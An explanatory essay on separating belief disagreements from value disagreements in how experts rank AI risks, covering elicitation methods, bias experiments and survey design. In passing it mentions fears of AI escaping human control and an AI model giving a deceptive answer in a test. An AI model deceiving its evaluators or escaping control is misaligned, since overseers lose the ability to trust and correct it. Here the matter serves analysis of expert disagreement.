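# Separating Disagreements About Probability from Disagreements About Values in AI Risk Rankings

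## What can two people disagree about when they rank AI risks?

Governments, companies and research funders have to decide which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) to deal with first. They often ask experts to rank the risks, and the experts disagree. Some researchers put rare catastrophes at the top, such as human extinction or an attack that kills millions of people. Others start with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a struggle over attention, preparedness and funding, and say it affects which risks governments and firms address.

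Two people may rank the same AI risks differently because they expect different things to happen, or because they expect the same things but care about them differently. Either difference alone can produce opposite rankings, and readers can't tell from most public statements about AI risk which one lies behind them.

### The two sides

Researchers who put catastrophe first, many of whom work in AI safety, mostly fear that developers will build AI systems that people cannot control, while nobody has a reliable way to give such systems acceptable goals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*.

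Researchers who put everyday harm first, many of them from AI ethics, look at systems already in use, such as a biased program that hurts someone's chance of getting a job or a loan, with the worst effects on people who were already badly off. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in a CNN interview that talk of hypothetical future machines draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Present harm can also be large. The Nation's main example is the Israeli army's reported use of an AI tool to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza.

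A person's field and professional circle are useful but imperfect guides to which side they take. A shared employer can be a poor guide, as three former Google AI researchers show. Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the founding work on modern AI and left Google in 2023, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Gebru and Sara Hooker also used to work at Google. Hooker said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction does not keep her up at night and that misinformation is a serious risk.

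AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart and rarely engage with each other's arguments, which is one reason so few have set out exactly where they differ. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Yet 51% of researchers with two or more papers had a mixed record. That figure probably overstates how many people work seriously on both, because the study sorted papers by keywords and a single safety term in an ethics paper made it "mixed". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each of 3,555 papers dealt with the other field's arguments, and checked part of its work by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

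Some people refuse to choose between present harms and existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a comparable permanent loss). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that many advocates of work on existential risk also take present harms into account. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and other risks. Someone who would gladly fund work on both must still put one above the other in a ranking.

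### Probability, severity and moral weight

A simple model separates three judgements that go into a ranking.

Probability is how likely a person thinks a stated event is within a stated period. Severity is how much harm of each kind the event would do if it happened, counted in deaths, money, rights violated and so on. Moral weight is how much one unit of a given harm counts against one unit of another, for example how many stolen dollars are as bad as one death. The score of a risk is their product:

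score = probability × severity × moral weight

When an event does several kinds of harm, each kind has its own severity and weight. The score is the sum of severity times weight across all the kinds of harm, multiplied by the event's probability. In an invented example, two people agree that an accident has a 10% probability and would kill 50 people and destroy $20 million of property. One counts a death as equal to a loss of $10 million and gets a score of 0.1 × (50 × 10 + 20) = 52. The other counts a death as equal to a loss of $2 million and gets a score of 0.1 × (50 × 2 + 20) = 12.

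Probability and severity are beliefs about the world, so a person can be wrong about them. If the accident happens and kills 400 people, an estimate of 50 was too low. Moral weight is a value. Two people could read the same statistics and still disagree about how many dollars a death is worth, and no count of the dead would settle it. New facts do sometimes change how much people care about a harm, as when someone learns that a wrongful refusal of benefits often ends in eviction. In the model's terms, that person has usually revised a severity, because the harm turned out to be larger than it looked.

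People mix the three in everyday speech. When Hooker says extinction is not credible, she is talking about probability. When she calls misinformation serious, she could mean that it does a lot of damage (severity), that this kind of damage is especially bad (moral weight), or both.

Two people ranking AI risks don't need to argue about the probability of most everyday harms. AI-assisted fraud, for example, is certain to happen this year, but they can still disagree about how many victims there will be, how much each will lose and how much that matters. Probability is often what they dispute most when the risk is a catastrophe, because nobody can estimate it directly from past cases.

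Because the model simply multiplies its terms, it treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths, which some people reject. Some also believe that certain rights should never be traded for other goods, a view that no finite weight can express. The model is still useful as a checklist, because each person who uses it has to state which term they dispute.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) make a similar distinction in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They suggest that the dispute between safety and ethics researchers stems partly from how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape human control. They also see a difference in values, with safety research leaning towards the greatest good of the greatest number and ethics research towards those who carry the heaviest burdens. They base this on their reading of the literature and did not measure either difference,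 so they cannot say which is larger.

### What else enters a ranking

A probability means little without a time period. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking in any given year, the chance is about 5% over five years, just under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. Two people with identical expectations could report figures more than ten times apart because they had different periods in mind. Hubinger spoke of a decade. The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged the five years to 2030. They took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's answers and may revise their own.

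The event needs to be defined as carefully as the period. Catastrophic harm generally means a rare event with very large losses, but each study sets its own threshold. In the MIT study, an event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy across a civilization. Human extinction is far above that threshold. Someone who thinks a $100 billion loss is quite likely and extinction is nearly impossible could therefore sound alarmist or sceptical, depending on which event a survey asks about.

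Time horizon can also reflect a person's values, when they give less weight to harm in the distant future than to harm today. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". 42% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. These averages are rough, because only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship, and only about one in ten of the people invited replied. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a person might expect AGI late, give less weight to distant harms, or think that work done now would be wasted.

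Two people who disagree about whether work on a risk would be wasted have different beliefs about its tractability, meaning how much of the harm a given effort would prevent. Beliefs about tractability don't change the size of a risk, but they can reverse the order in which it makes sense to act. If a grant would remove 1% of a risk that scores 5, it would prevent 0.05 units of harm. If the same grant would remove 20% of a risk that scores 1, it would prevent 0.2 units. A funder could therefore call the larger risk more important and, without contradiction, fund work on the smaller one.

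Both sides use arguments of this kind. Roytburg and Miller describe two of them. The "scoping" complaint against AI ethics is that it is hard to turn calls for justice or inclusivity into changes in a machine-learning system. The "distraction" complaint against AI safety is that work on extinction draws money and talent away from people who are suffering now. This second complaint is partly about how resources move, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* objects that it assumes a zero-sum relationship between regulating current harms and regulating future ones.

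Finally, the wording of the question matters. "How concerned are you?" measures worry, which may depend on how vivid or close a danger feels. "How important is this risk?" comes nearest to measuring the score in the model. Answers to "What should have priority for funding?" also depend on tractability and how much others already spend. Respondents who hold one consistent view can therefore rank the same risks in three different orders. In Field's results, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them agreed with both statements. These answers are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve some concern, but a survey with only one of the two questions would have given a very different impression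 of the group.

### One ranking, several explanations

Even when the event, the period and the wording are all fixed, we can't tell from a ranking what caused it. In a hypothetical example, X and Y compare an everyday harm with a catastrophe. Both regard the everyday harm as certain and score it 1. X scores the catastrophe 5 and ranks it first, while Y scores it 0.5 and ranks it second.

Let the harm that the catastrophe would do, as both first picture it, be one unit of severity. A moral weight of 100 then means that one such catastrophe is as bad as a hundred of the everyday harms. The scores of X and Y fit all of the following accounts:

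| What X and Y disagree about | X: probability × severity × weight | Y: probability × severity × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% × 1 × 100 = 5 | 0.5% × 1 × 100 = 0.5 |
| Severity | 2% × 2.5 × 100 = 5 | 2% × 0.25 × 100 = 0.5 |
| Moral weight | 2% × 1 × 250 = 5 | 2% × 1 × 25 = 0.5 |
| Probability and moral weight | 4% × 1 × 125 = 5 | 1% × 1 × 50 = 0.5 |

The belief gap is the part of a ranking difference that comes from different probabilities or severities, and the value gap is the part that comes from different moral weights. The tenfold difference between X and Y is entirely a belief gap if they differ only over probability or only over severity, and entirely a value gap if they differ only over moral weight. In the last row, both gaps are present, and dividing the total between them requires a separate method.

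X and Y rank the two risks in the same way in every row, and their scores are the same too. Nobody can tell from the rankings alone which account is true, and a larger survey that asked only for rankings would not help. Someone has to ask X and Y about at least one of the ingredients separately.

Suppose X and Y both come to accept a 2% probability of the catastrophe. If they had differed only over probability and shared a moral weight of 100, each now scores the catastrophe at 2 and ranks it first. If they had differed only over moral weight, they already accepted 2%, so their dispute is unchanged.

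This test is hard to apply to the public dispute because the participants seldom state all the terms. Hubinger gave a probability but no weight. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says the real counter-argument to such claims is about their framing, not about numbers and probabilities. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says the foremost concern should be to prevent suffering known to be possible. A reader cannot tell whether its priorities would change if the probability of extinction were higher.

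### Why the source of the gap matters

Evidence can narrow a belief gap. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims wherever possible, for example by measuring how much current AI systems add to the risk of bioterrorism. For events that have never happened, researchers have to rely largely on forecasts instead of past data. They have therefore compared the forecasts of domain experts, who work on the risk in question, with those of superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts were unusually accurate in past tournaments.

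People can still disagree about values after accepting the same evidence. Dealing with that disagreement requires argument about what matters, compromise or a vote. As one compromise, Bristow and colleagues propose giving different government departments responsibility for different concerns, so that neither side has to persuade the other first. They also point to public assemblies on AI as a democratic way to make such decisions.

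Mistaking one gap for the other wastes effort. Technical reports from X won't change Y's ranking if the two differ only in moral weight. If they differ only in probability, a vote would decide a factual question by majority opinion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask for a shared vocabulary that distinguishes empirical disputes from value conflicts, partly because they think some of the disagreement is legitimate and a healthy field should keep it.

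## Do people's values affect the probabilities they report?

Asking X and Y separately how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be reveals the source of their disagreement only if neither answer influences the other. If X names a high probability partly because X cares so much about the outcome, a researcher will record a difference in values as a difference in beliefs. The psychologist Ward Edwards warned in 1962 that the standard theory of rational choice is very hard to apply unless people form their probabilities independently of their utilities, meaning how good or bad the outcomes are for them. Harris (2009) quotes this warning in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* and tests whether people meet the condition.

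### What a bet reveals about a belief

Economists and statisticians often trust people's choices more than their words, because a person who can lose money has a reason to be careful. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a stated catastrophe happens within ten years, and Ana thinks the chance is 10%. If a dollar will always be worth the same to her, she should pay up to $10 for the ticket, and an observer can work out her probability from the highest price she will pay.

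But suppose the catastrophe would destroy the economy and make money useless. Ana would then pay nothing for the ticket, however likely she thought the catastrophe was. In a milder disaster, where a dollar kept a fifth of its present worth to her, she would pay $2, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she puts the chance at 2%. Ben really does put it at 2% and expects money to keep its full worth, so he also pays $2. The general rule, leaving interest aside, is:

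highest price = $100 × probability × worth of a dollar if the event happens

The price fixes only the product of probability and value, so Ana and Ben look identical. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, in which a prize's worth depends on the state of the world when it is received. This can also make someone's probability look too high. A homeowner who thinks a fire has a 1% chance, and who would need money twice as badly after one, will pay $2 for $100 of cover and so seem to think the chance is 2%.

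*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) examines whether three elicitation procedures avoid the problem. In the first, the expert names a price for a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. The second, a scoring rule, pays the expert more the closer the stated probability comes to what happens. In the third, a lottery procedure, the expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance of winning, which the researcher adjusts until the expert has no preference.

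The lottery, scoring rules and promissory notes all recover the expert's real probability if every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert. If it isn't, the lottery still works as long as the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event, which Kadane and colleagues call the no-stakes condition. Under that condition, scoring rules and promissory notes become accurate only as the payments shrink towards zero. When the expert has other stakes and values extra dollars unequally, any of the three can give the wrong probability. In the extreme case of a market at equilibrium, a trader who has already bought insurance up to the point where more is not worth the price will report the market's price as her probability, whatever she believes.

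Nobody meets the no-stakes condition for a catastrophe that might kill them. In the lottery procedure, let p be Ana's real probability and k the worth of the prize in the catastrophe, relative to its worth otherwise. The prize that depends on the catastrophe is worth p × k to her. The prize with a known chance q can reach her whether or not the catastrophe happens, so it is worth q × (p × k + 1 − p). She has no preference when the two are equal:

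q = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

With p at 10% and k at one fifth, the researcher records about 2.2%. With k at zero, the researcher records zero.

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued more generally that a person's bets can't determine her probabilities on their own, because they don't show what money is worth to her in each state of the world. Their example involves two currencies. In a simplified version, a euro is normally worth one dollar, but in a crisis it would buy two. Carla will pay 10 cents today for a ticket that pays a dollar in a crisis, and 90 cents for one that pays a dollar if there is no crisis. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states infers a 10% chance of a crisis. An observer who assumes this about the euro instead infers 20/110, or about 18%, because a ticket for a euro in a crisis is worth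 20 cents to Carla and a ticket for a euro otherwise is worth 90. Both observers can explain all of her choices.

This argument rules out bets as a way to check the probabilities people report, but it does not show that those probabilities are distorted, because most AI risk surveys ask for a number without a bet. Even a tournament that pays for accuracy cannot reward a correct forecast of human extinction, since no one would be left to collect. Evidence about whether values influence stated probabilities has to come from experiments that vary the stakes while keeping the facts the same.

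### Do people judge worse outcomes more likely?

Harris ran seven such experiments online, five of which also appear in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009). Most earlier research could not answer the question, because the worst real events are also rarer and get more news coverage. Harris therefore showed people the probability as a picture. In his first experiment, participants saw pictures of an orchard, with 2,236 coloured cells representing apple trees, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter picking an apple at random would get a bad one. Half of the participants were told that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the rest that they were only sour. Everyone saw the same three pictures, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the orchard.

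People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. The effect appeared again in an exact repeat and in a third study with new colours and proportions. Harris's test statistics imply an average difference of roughly three to five percentage points. The effect then disappeared when he switched to a story about a bomber that had to drop its bomb over either a city or empty fields.

| Study | Story | What differed between groups | Participants analysed | Difference in estimates |
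|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchard | Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | Higher for poison |
| 2 | Orchard, exact repeat | Poisonous or sour apples | 100 | Higher for poison |
| 3 | Orchard, new pictures | Poisonous or sour apples | 227 | Higher for poison |
| 4 | Bomber | City or empty fields | 61 | None found |
| 5 | Bomber, with a grid | City or empty fields | 110 | None found |
| 6 | Orchard, poison only | Farmer can or cannot act | 192 | Higher if he can act |
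| 7 | Falling aircraft debris | Town or wasteland; site still open to choice or not | 205 | Higher for the town; clearest if the choice is open |

Harris explains the pattern by the consequences of mistakes. If the farmer underestimates the danger of poison, he may fail to keep his daughter out of the orchard. If he overestimates it, he goes to unnecessary trouble. A careful adviser who is unsure of the right number would therefore give a higher estimate. Nobody can do anything about the falling bomb, so an error in either direction does no harm.

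Study 6 tested this directly. Participants read about a farmer whose daughter was at risk from poisonous apples. In one version, he had run out of ways to protect her. In the other, he wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to build an electric fence, which might itself hurt her. Participants who thought they were helping with the decision gave higher estimates, except when almost all the trees were poisonous.

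The last study gives weaker support. It combined severity with control, and the average estimates followed the predicted pattern, but the usual test for an interaction was not significant. Harris reports a significant severity effect when the site could still be chosen, but the printed test value of 2.51 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, well above the usual limit of 0.05. A separate test of the whole predicted pattern did support his account.

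Harris and colleagues conclude that utilities do not intrinsically bias probability estimates, because people inflate a number only when a decision may depend on it. That distinction matters for psychology, but it is little reassurance to someone reading a survey. Respondents who hope that governments will act on their answers are in the same position as the farmer's adviser, and may inflate their numbers too.

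They may not notice that they are leaning either way. Harris thinks the effect probably changes people's own estimates and not only what they report, though he says this is hard to settle conclusively. He cites an experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999) in which pairs of participants bargained over a used truck and privately estimated their opponent's limit. Their estimates were too optimistic, even though the opponent never saw them and exaggerating brought no advantage. When the opponents revealed their true limits at the end, some participants concluded that the opponents were lying.

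Other work gives little support to the idea that people generally shift their probabilities towards what they hope or fear. Harris found no effect in four studies of desirable outcomes. He also cites Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), who found wishful thinking in only 30% of about 1,300 judgements. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that people mistake the arousal they feel about high stakes for a sign that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016) tried and failed to reproduce this, and their combined analysis of the data favoured no effect.

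Evidence from professionals is harder to interpret. Radiographers have overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe storms. Harris points out that these bad outcomes are also the rarer ones, and people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events whether or not they are bad. An AI catastrophe would be both rare and severe, so either its rarity or its severity could explain an inflated forecast.

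Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe consider it both terrible and preventable, the combination that raised estimates in Harris's experiments. A sceptic who thinks nothing useful can be done has less reason to raise their estimate. The experiments don't show how large the resulting gap between the two groups would be. The participants were members of the public looking at coloured cells, and they answered on a scale with steps of five percentage points, so nobody could choose between 0.5% and 2%. A shift of three percentage points hardly matters to a forecast of 50%, but it would quadruple a forecast of 1%.

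### Feelings about a technology

People also have feelings about AI in general, before anyone describes a particular event. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how much they like it, so a technology they like seems less risky and more beneficial. They introduced this shortcut, the affect heuristic, to explain why people usually rate risky activities as less beneficial, even though risky activities in the real world tend to be useful, since societies have little reason to permit dangerous and useless ones.

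In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and solar power. Half had about five seconds per rating, too little for much deliberation, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings across participants was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, so hurried students seemed to link higher benefit with lower risk more strongly. Correlations within each person's own ratings showed a smaller difference, of borderline statistical significance.

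The second experiment is more informative because it changed people's impressions. Students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. A text that described nuclear power as safe, without mentioning its advantages, lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Texts that stressed high benefits also tended to lower judged risk.

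Individual answers were much less regular than the averages. Only half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise did not change. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment in two larger studies (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) and confirmed most of the pattern, except that telling people about low benefits did not change how risky they thought the technology was. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed to produce the predicted result in the original experiment.

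Finucane and colleagues asked people how risky each technology was, not how probable a specific event was. A person who answers "8 out of 10" may be thinking of likelihood, severity or a general dislike. In the model's terms, a risk rating is closer to the whole score than to its first factor. The experiments are a good reason to distrust "How risky is AI?" as a measure of belief, but they are much weaker evidence that an enthusiast and a critic would give different probabilities for a specific event, such as AI causing a million deaths by 2030.

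Strong feelings can also distort people's rankings without changing the probabilities they report. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that fear leads people to neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of protective measures. Someone might sincerely put a catastrophe at one in ten thousand and then rank it as if it were one in ten. A survey would record the probability correctly, but multiplying it by severity and moral weight would not reproduce that person's ranking.

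### Whom people count as an expert

Most people cannot work out the chance of an AI catastrophe for themselves and rely on specialists, and their values may influence which specialists they believe. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues call this cultural cognition, the tendency of people to adopt factual beliefs that fit the outlook of the groups they belong to. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman surveyed 1,500 American adults and sorted them by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. They then described to participants a fictional scientist with impressive credentials, and varied the position he took on climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns.

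Participants were more willing to call the scientist an expert when his conclusion suited their outlook. Anyone who does this repeatedly will come to think that most experts agree with them. They can then report an honest average of the expert views they trust without consciously adjusting it to fit their values.

People's previous beliefs, rather than their values, could explain the result. If Dana already has good reason to think nuclear waste is safe, she has some evidence that a professor who says the opposite is unreliable. A rational person with no political loyalties might react the same way. Kahan and his colleagues measured values and assigned the scientist's position at random, but they could not assign people's previous beliefs, which often correlate with their values.

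The same ambiguity would affect a study of AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who mostly write papers with people from their own field. If each group trusts its colleagues more than outsiders, the two fields could keep reporting different probabilities, either out of loyalty or because they have read different evidence. None of the experiments described here involved AI or tested experienced forecasters. Researchers could test the effect of values more directly by giving AI experts the same evidence about the same event, varying how much harm the event would do or whether anyone could still prevent it, and checking whether the experts' probabilities changed.

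### Can a scientist report a probability without a value judgement?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether values belong in scientific conclusions even when nobody is biased. Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument that they do in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on a value judgment about how bad it would be to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. The risk of making either mistake is called inductive risk. For example, we should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

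A small calculation shows how this affects public statements about AI. Suppose an expert must either warn of a threat or say there is none. A false alarm costs F and a missed threat costs M. Warning has the lower expected cost when:

probability > F / (F + M)

If missing the threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the expert should warn when the probability is above 1%, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, only when it is above 50%. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could disagree about whether it is a "credible" threat. A remark like Hooker's that extinction is not a credible threat may reflect a lower probability or a higher threshold.

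Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine. Whether it is safe enough depends on whether it is meant for children or animals, and the scientist who tests it may not know which. No single safety threshold could suit every use, but a probability is useful for all of them.

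Rudner anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. This seems right, since a person can be 5% confident of rain without first deciding that the evidence for "my confidence is 5%" is strong enough. But people still have to decide how to report their degree of belief, and someone with only a vague sense of the chance has to choose a figure.

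*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by Heather Douglas, applies the argument to an earlier stage of research. Douglas describes studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and others who examined the same slides years later reached different counts. A borderline slide has to go into one category, and wrongly counting a tumour could lead to unnecessary regulation, while missing one could lead to people getting sick. These decisions affect the counts, and therefore any probability a statistician later calculates from them.

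Others have found similar choices at other steps. Eric Winsberg (2012), in *Values and Uncertainties in the Predictions of Global Climate Models*, argued that modellers' past decisions about what to predict well affect the uncertainties they can report today. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, pointed to the last step, where an adviser who must translate a belief into a rough category such as "unlikely" has to choose which way to err when the belief falls near a boundary.

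### What remains when the event is precisely defined

Jeffrey's position is strongest for the kind of forecasts that surveys and tournaments collect. When a question specifies the event, the period and a numerical scale, respondents don't have to decide what counts as "credible" or "soon". The MIT study's threshold of a million deaths reflects a judgement about which losses deserve attention, but every respondent was given the same threshold, so that judgement cannot explain why their probabilities differ.

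Gaps in the definition give respondents back some of this freedom. If a million people die in a war in which AI helps to choose targets, someone who wants technology companies to take responsibility may say that AI caused the deaths. That person will then report a higher probability than someone who would blame the generals. A follow-up question could reveal that both expect exactly the same events.

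How forecasters interpret evidence is harder to fix with better wording. They have to decide whether they can learn much about future models from an AI model's deceptive answer in an artificial test. When the evidence is unclear, they may lean toward the conclusion that seems safer, like Douglas's pathologists. They also choose what to read. Someone who cares deeply about extinction may spend ten years studying how it could happen and end up assigning it a higher probability. That person's values helped produce the belief, but it is still a belief, and new evidence could show that it is wrong.

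Deliberate caution can instead cause the seriousness of an outcome to be counted twice. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2% but reports 4%, because underestimating it seems worse than overestimating it. An official who multiplies the report by a severity of 1 and a moral weight of 100 gets a score of 4 instead of 2, even though the weight already accounts for the catastrophe's seriousness. Jeffrey's division of labour works only if forecasters leave adjusting for seriousness to the people who make the decision.

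Stating probabilities as numbers at least avoids some of the misunderstandings that arise with words. Harris describes research in which readers interpreted the same phrase, such as "a slight chance", differently depending on how common and how serious the medical problem was. When a doctor uses "possibly" in giving bad news, patients may even think the doctor is being tactful and assume that the real chance is high.

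On the evidence so far, a numerical forecast of a well-defined event is a usable but imperfect measure of belief. The distortions found in controlled experiments are small or depend on vague questions. Nothing in this research suggests that caution alone could explain why one expert says 5% and another says 50%. But a shift of a few percentage points could fully account for a tenfold difference between very small probabilities, and nobody has measured the effect in that range.

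### When beliefs influence stated values

People's beliefs about probability can also affect the values they report. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely may call it unimportant. This is reasonable as an overall judgement, since a low probability lowers the risk's score. It is a mistake only when the low probability also affects their answer about how much the catastrophe would matter morally if it happened.

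People may find it difficult to keep their probability judgments separate from their values. Someone who thinks a scenario is science fiction has probably spent little time imagining it and may refuse to take a hypothetical question about it seriously. The nuclear power experiment by Finucane and colleagues is an indirect parallel, because reading that the technology was safe made students rate it as more useful too. But usefulness is partly a factual matter, and the students did not compare one harm with another, so the experiment does not measure how probability judgments affect moral weights.

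The resulting error could be large. Suppose X puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and Y puts it at 0.5%, but both would, on reflection, give it a moral weight of 100. When asked for that weight, X answers 100, but Y answers 20 because the scenario seems far-fetched. A researcher who multiplies each person's probability by their stated weight gets 5 for X and 0.1 for Y, a fiftyfold difference instead of a tenfold one, and wrongly attributes the extra factor of five to a difference in values.

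An inflated probability produces the opposite error. If X and Y both believe in a 2% chance but X reports 4% out of caution, the researcher will mistake X's greater concern about missing a catastrophe for a twofold difference in belief. A correlation between the answers to the two questions cannot show which one influenced the other. To find out, a researcher would have to change one and check whether the other changes, for example by asking Y to assume that the catastrophe is certain and seeing whether Y's stated weight stays at 20.

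## How can a survey ask separately for likelihood, severity and moral weight?

A survey can separate the three judgements by changing what respondents assume. To give a probability, they estimate how likely an event is. To judge severity, they assume the event has happened and estimate how much damage it did. To reveal their moral weights, they compare two losses of stated size, so they have nothing to predict. Someone who regards an AI catastrophe as science fiction can still say whether a thousand deaths are worse than $10 billion stolen from households.

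### Asking for a probability

A probability question has to specify the event and the period, as in "What is the chance that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, attackers who used AI to plan or carry out a biological attack will kill at least one million people?" The survey should also name the people who will decide whether an unclear case counts.

Asking for a numerical probability lets sceptics express doubt without having to prove that a harm is impossible. The sociologist Allan Mazur points out in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981) that it is very hard to show that an effect is absent or an event impossible. If an opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons a year harms the body, nobody can prove that it does no harm at all. Similarly, a sceptic cannot prove that AI will never help to kill a million people, but can put the chance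 at 1 in 10,000.

Respondents also need to know what to assume about laws and policies. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argue in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* that the harm a drug does depends on the law as well as the chemical. They want any table of drug harms to have at least two rows per drug, one for the present law and one for a different law.

AI risks depend on policy in the same way. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of the attack is 3% if governments pass no new AI laws and 1% if they do. One thinks there is a 50% chance of new laws and reports 2%. The other thinks there is a 90% chance and reports 1.2%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about politics. To find this out, researchers would have to ask for a probability under each scenario.

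Listing possible causes in a survey question can also change the answers. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The researchers removed three branches from some copies, including the ignition and the starting system. Students with those copies should have raised their estimated share of failures under "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. A survey that mentions only bioweapons and cyberattacks may therefore make respondents overlook other routes to catastrophe. Giving only half of them the list would at least show how much it affects their answers.

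If the event will happen or fail to happen within a few years, researchers can reward accuracy with a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, is a penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and reports 10% expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the same person reports 30%, the expected penalty rises to 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13. Reporting honestly is therefore in people's interest, at least if they have no other stake in the event.

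The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to report very small probabilities carefully. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5% but reports 5% raises their expected penalty by only about 0.002, even though the reported figure is ten times what they believe.

### Asking for severity

The severity question starts where the probability question ends: "Assume that the attack has happened. How many people did it kill?" A single number is not enough, because the event covers everything from one million deaths upwards. Respondents should instead spread 100% over several ranges. One invented answer looks like this:

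| Deaths, given the attack | Chance | Typical number in the range | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 million | 70% | 2 million | 1.4 million |
| 3 to 30 million | 25% | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| More than 30 million | 5% | 200 million | 10 million |

The average is 13.9 million deaths, and the least likely range accounts for almost three quarters of it. If the survey had asked only for the most likely number, it would have recorded about 2 million and made the expected harm look about one seventh as large. Two experts could agree on the most likely number and still disagree sharply about the average.

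Respondents answer the same question for every other kind of harm, such as economic damage or the number of people who lose their homes. For an everyday harm such as AI-assisted fraud, they need to estimate only the amounts. An expert might estimate that it will cost households between $50 billion and $400 billion over five years, and most probably about $150 billion.

People usually make such ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people try to name limits that have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the truth falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Specialists make the same mistake. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did.

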